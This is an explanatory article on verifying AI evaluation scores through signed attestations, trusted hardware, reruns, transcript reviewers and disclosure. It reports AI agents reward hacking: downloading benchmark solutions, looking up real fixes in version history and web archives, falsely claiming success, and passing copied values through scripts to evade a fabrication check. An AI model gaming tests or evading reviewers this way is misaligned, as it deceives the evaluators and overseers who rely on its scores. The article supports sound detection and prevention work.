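Software engineers already have standard formats for such records. The in-toto project defines a general one, in which an attestation names a file by its content hash and makes a claim about it. The claim can be build provenance in the format of SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, which describes how a build system produced the file and from what source. It can also be a test result. Here is how in-toto's test-result fields might record the candidate from the first example, which passed 860 of 1,000 cases against a baseline of 900:

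| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | The candidate's model file and its content hash |
| Type of claim | Test result |
| Result | Failed |
| Configuration | Content hashes of the scorer, test cases, baseline and tolerance setting |
| URL | Address of the full log |
| Passed tests | Names of 860 cases |
| Failed tests | Names of 140 cases |

The evaluation server then signs the whole record. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* shows how to do this with a free tool called cosign.

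Before a release, a program can check the signature, compare the subject's hash with the model about to ship, and compare the configuration hashes with the approved versions. It should read the result only after these checks pass. To fail closed, it has to block the release if the record is missing. SLSA also defines a shorter signed summary of who checked a file, under what policy, and whether it passed. Later users can rely on the summary if they trust whoever did the checks.

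The test-result format lets a reader count the passed cases, but it has no field for a numerical score such as a ROUGE score of 43.0. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* explains that a team can define its own type of claim when no existing type is suitable.

A record of where a score came from can be useful even if it isn't signed. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that makes coding models, gives every run an identifier and stores its inputs, settings and outputs as linked records, so staff can trace any evaluation result back to the training run behind it. This helps them find accidental mix-ups, but it offers less protection against someone who can edit the records.

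### Correctly signed and still wrong

Suppose the scorer wrongly passes 30 answers, as in the first example, so the record lists the result as "passed". Every hash matches and the signature is valid, because the approved scorer did produce that result, so these checks don't detect the error. The Ultralytics attestations had the same limit.

When someone discovers a fault in a scorer, the team can search the records for that scorer's hash, find all the scores it produced, and recalculate them.

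A signature also proves little if the signer lies about what it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. The process has four main steps:

1. The shielded environment starts, and the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded into it.
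2. The model's developer and the auditor check this measurement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and data.
3. The environment runs the test code on the model in a sandbox.
4. It publishes a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data.

Neither side has to show the other its secrets. A user can later get proof that a reply came from the model that received the score.

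Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's servers with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded environment, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
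| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The shielded environment cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary server and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that matches the ordinary server's cost relative to the graphics processor. At 1.84 tokens per second, an agent's run of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. Most of the overhead comes from the lack of a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with one to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

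The model was compressed to fit into the available memory, so the attested score belongs to the compressed model. Excluding replies that the scoring code could not read raises its accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%. The hardware would attest either figure, and a regression check that included those replies for the baseline but excluded them for the candidate could hide a drop of 6 points.

Users must also trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found attacks on several such systems. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this reliance on hardware security. It proves mathematically that a program carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe zkML, an existing system of this kind, as orders of magnitude slower, but they give no cost for it.

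### Running the scorer and the agent again

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested whether recorded passes would hold up. They ran five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and repeated 50 of its tasks five times with each agent. They also used public leaderboard runs by five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. They trusted a pass only if it met four conditions:

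- The benchmark's own scorer confirms the pass when it marks the saved files again.
- The agent's answers can be traced to a calculation or a permitted source.
- The agent did not claim success while its work had a concrete defect.
- Five repeated runs all end in the same band: pass, partial credit or fail.

Most recorded passes failed at least one condition:

| Passes that remain | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
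|---|---|---|
| All recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| After running the scorer again | 50 | 156 |
| After also requiring five consistent runs | 34 | 90 |
| After also checking the answers and claims | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

An untrusted pass may still be correct. On Agents' Last Exam, the team could not rerun the scorer offline for ten of the 84 passes, so it counted them as failures. Excluding those ten, the trusted share is 25.7%. In another 23 cases, the scorer ran but did not confirm the pass. Running the scorer five times on the same files always gave the same verdict, so randomness in the scorer does not explain these cases. The saved files or the offline environment may have differed from those in the original run.

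The requirement for consistent runs is also demanding. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the chance that five runs all agree is

p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵

A task that the agent solves with probability p = 0.9 would fail the check 41% of the time. The check was the largest cause of rejection on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes failed it.

The results are still a reason not to rely on one run per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. On repeat runs, recorded passes tended to score lower and recorded failures higher, as one would expect from chance. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average over all tasks rose by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a rise of 0.03, or 3 percentage points, would exceed the 2-point tolerance in the earlier example.

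Even five runs may be too few. In one set of tests, 25% of Sonnet's 87 tasks changed band, while in another, with 50 of the same tasks and the same settings, 46% did. The rule also doesn't check whether the repeats match the original score. It counted one pass by Gemini 3.6 Flash as trusted although all five repeats scored zero. A regression check would need to catch such a case.

In both comparisons between successive models on Terminal-Bench, the newer model still had more passes after the checks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded passes rose from 19 to 37 and trusted passes from 2 to 14. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, recorded passes rose from 34 to 47 and trusted passes from 16 to 27.

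### When the agent writes part of the evidence

Sediqin and colleagues decide whether an agent earned a pass by tracing the source of each correct value in its answer. The source may be the output of a program the agent ran, a file it read, or text it typed itself. If the task required a calculation and the log contains no source for the value, they take three votes from a language model on whether the agent made the value up or copied it.

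On Agents' Last Exam, this check flagged 10 of 97 runs for Claude Opus 5 and 49 of 97 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's 49 flags and Sonnet's 14 by hand and upheld them all. A flag means only that the log contains no calculation, not that the agent intended to cheat.

An agent can defeat this check because the agent produces much of the log. The team planted correct answers in runs that the check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 when the value had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 when a program that the agent had run wrote the value into the answer. A copied number that passes through a short script therefore looks like a calculated one. The hand review could not reveal this weakness because it covered only flagged runs.

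A partial remedy is to separate the harness's records from inferences about the run. *Transect* (2026), a tool for reviewing long agent runs, extracts facts such as operator messages directly from the log and uses language models for judgements such as what the agent was working on. It links each item to its source. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly uses a simple text search to find failed commands and a language model to judge whether an agent refused a task. Recorded facts are stronger evidence when they come from outside the agent's environment, as with BenchShield's record of what the harness does.

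### Cheating on public leaderboards

A false score can also come from the people who submit results to a public leaderboard, because they write the agent harness and can put answers in it. The Meerkat audit of published agent runs found this harness-level cheating in more than 1,000 runs. In total, it found violations in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks. These counts do not show what share of all submissions is false.

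Terminal-Bench has published its response to cases on its own leaderboards. It distinguishes cheating, in which the submitter changes the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks, from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a loophole itself. It describes four cases:

- OpenBlock's agent OB-1 ran with altered time limits. The company told Terminal-Bench that it had not known this was cheating, and resubmitted.
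- OB-1 also contained encrypted solutions. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and the company apologised publicly.
- QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded each task's test files during setup. QuantFlow called this an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent began by writing a file of notes for itself. In several runs, it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed those scores to zero.

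Terminal-Bench says the agent in the ForgeCode case found the solutions online, so it treated the case as reward hacking. The Meerkat audit gives a different account of where they came from. The origin matters because, if the submitter had supplied the solutions, Terminal-Bench's rules would call for removing the whole submission rather than rescoring some runs.

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run and has an AI judge examine each one. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and Terminal-Bench plans to release the judge so that they can check their runs before submitting. Terminal-Bench also automatically checks each submission's settings and relies on other users to report cheating. A transcript requirement would not reliably expose encrypted solutions inside a program.

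### How often automated reviewers are wrong

The best published error rates for such a judge come from Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 labelled transcripts from Terminal-Bench 2. Harbor tested a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 995 of them:

| Behaviour | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harness-level cheating | 466 of 467 | 0 of 528 |
| Reward hacking by the model | 366 of 370 | 2 of 158 |

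These rates are excellent, but only 154 of the 1,000 transcripts are clean, whereas most runs on a real leaderboard may be honest. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved reward hacking, then at the rates in the second row the judge would find about 99 of them and also flag about 125 of the 9,900 honest runs. More than half of its flags would be wrong, so someone would have to review them before changing any scores. The estimate of 125 is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in the test. The judge also received written criteria for each kind of violation, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would detect new kinds.

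Other tasks are much harder for automated reviewers. The models that checked self-improving agents for harness tampering missed between 13% and 75% of it. Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which judges tried to detect agents' false claims that they had completed a task. The judges scored at most 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, partly because confident wording misled them. Sediqin and colleagues therefore rerun the scorer before deciding whether an agent's claim is false.

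### Poolside's leaked solutions

Poolside discovered reward hacking because a score was suspiciously high. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how a model in training improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump. An ordinary regression check looks for drops in score, so it would not have flagged this increase.

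The first cause was easy to fix. Each task contained the project's version history, including later changes, so the agent could look up the real repair. Poolside removed the later history. It found the same problem in three other benchmarks, though the published copies of one had already been fixed. It sent corrections to the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro and of Harbor's software.

The agents then looked for the projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub helped, but the harness needed the site to install software, and agents sometimes had good reasons to read other projects' code. When GitHub was blocked, the agents searched web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries. Poolside concluded that changes to the benchmark alone could not solve the problem while agents had access to the internet.

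It also tried a plain instruction not to copy solutions, which reduced cheating by an especially cheat-prone version of the model but did not stop it. The instruction also makes clear what counts as cheating, so penalising the agent is fairer. Some cases remain hard to judge. In one, an agent that had to rewrite the source code of a compiled program found a program for a similar problem on its author's website. Programmers also look up similar programs, and this one was not a copy of the answer.

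Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses a stricter setup. It removes a project's history before the agent starts, restores it only for scoring, and blocks internet access except to approved package registries. This may still leave a gap, because a registry can hold a later release of the project the agent has to repair. In one of Poolside's examples, an agent tried to download a release of the project from a registry.

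### CAISI's transcript reviews

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how CAISI, NIST's AI centre, found the cases of cheating in its logs. Checking a few transcripts by hand would probably miss rare cheating, so CAISI had language models read every transcript. It began with model reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search or any solution that differed from the intended one. Staff checked the flags, refined the rules and saved their decisions for testing later versions of the reviewers.

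CAISI made the reviewers more reliable by combining the verdicts of several models, giving them the intended solution, and showing them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. People confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, but NIST warns that the reviewers may have missed other cases and has not published their error rates.

The reviews also revealed poor instructions. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had forbidden agents to look up more information about a vulnerability, although it considered reading the program's source code reasonable. It had also never told agents that they must use the specified vulnerability. Correcting the rules reduced false alarms because reviewers no longer had to apply a rule that was stricter than CAISI intended. CAISI also recommends enforcing such rules by discarding runs that break them or marking those runs as failures.

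CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access. A team that did the same would need to test its baseline again, since looked-up answers might have raised the old score.

CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper with the UK's AI Security Institute on building and testing such reviewers. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* also points evaluators to Inspect Scout, a free tool for the purpose.

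### What to record and disclose

The US government's guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A newer draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much AI helps people do a task.

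The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on the January draft in July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and scorers for the models they compare, and to document any change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover agents in detail.

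CAISI recommends publishing transcripts, or at least a set from a representative subset of tasks. If the transcripts must stay secret, evaluators can still disclose their settings and how they looked for cheating. Because SWE-bench publishes its logs, outsiders could assess how much the leaked version history had affected its leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it.

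For a regression check, a team could apply this advice by keeping the following for both the baseline and the candidate:

- content hashes of the model, scorer, test cases and software environment
- the settings, including the tolerance, time limits and internet access
- the result of every attempt at every case
- the output files and transcripts, so that a corrected scorer or a new reviewer can examine them
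- the method of looking for cheating, and what the team did with the runs it flagged.

Published papers often leave out the details needed to check a score. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older kinds of benchmark. One person did all the scoring. None of the eight fully identified its software environment by content hash. An incomplete description does not make a result wrong, but a reader who repeated one of those eight evaluations and got a lower score could not tell from the paper whether the agent or the environment had changed.
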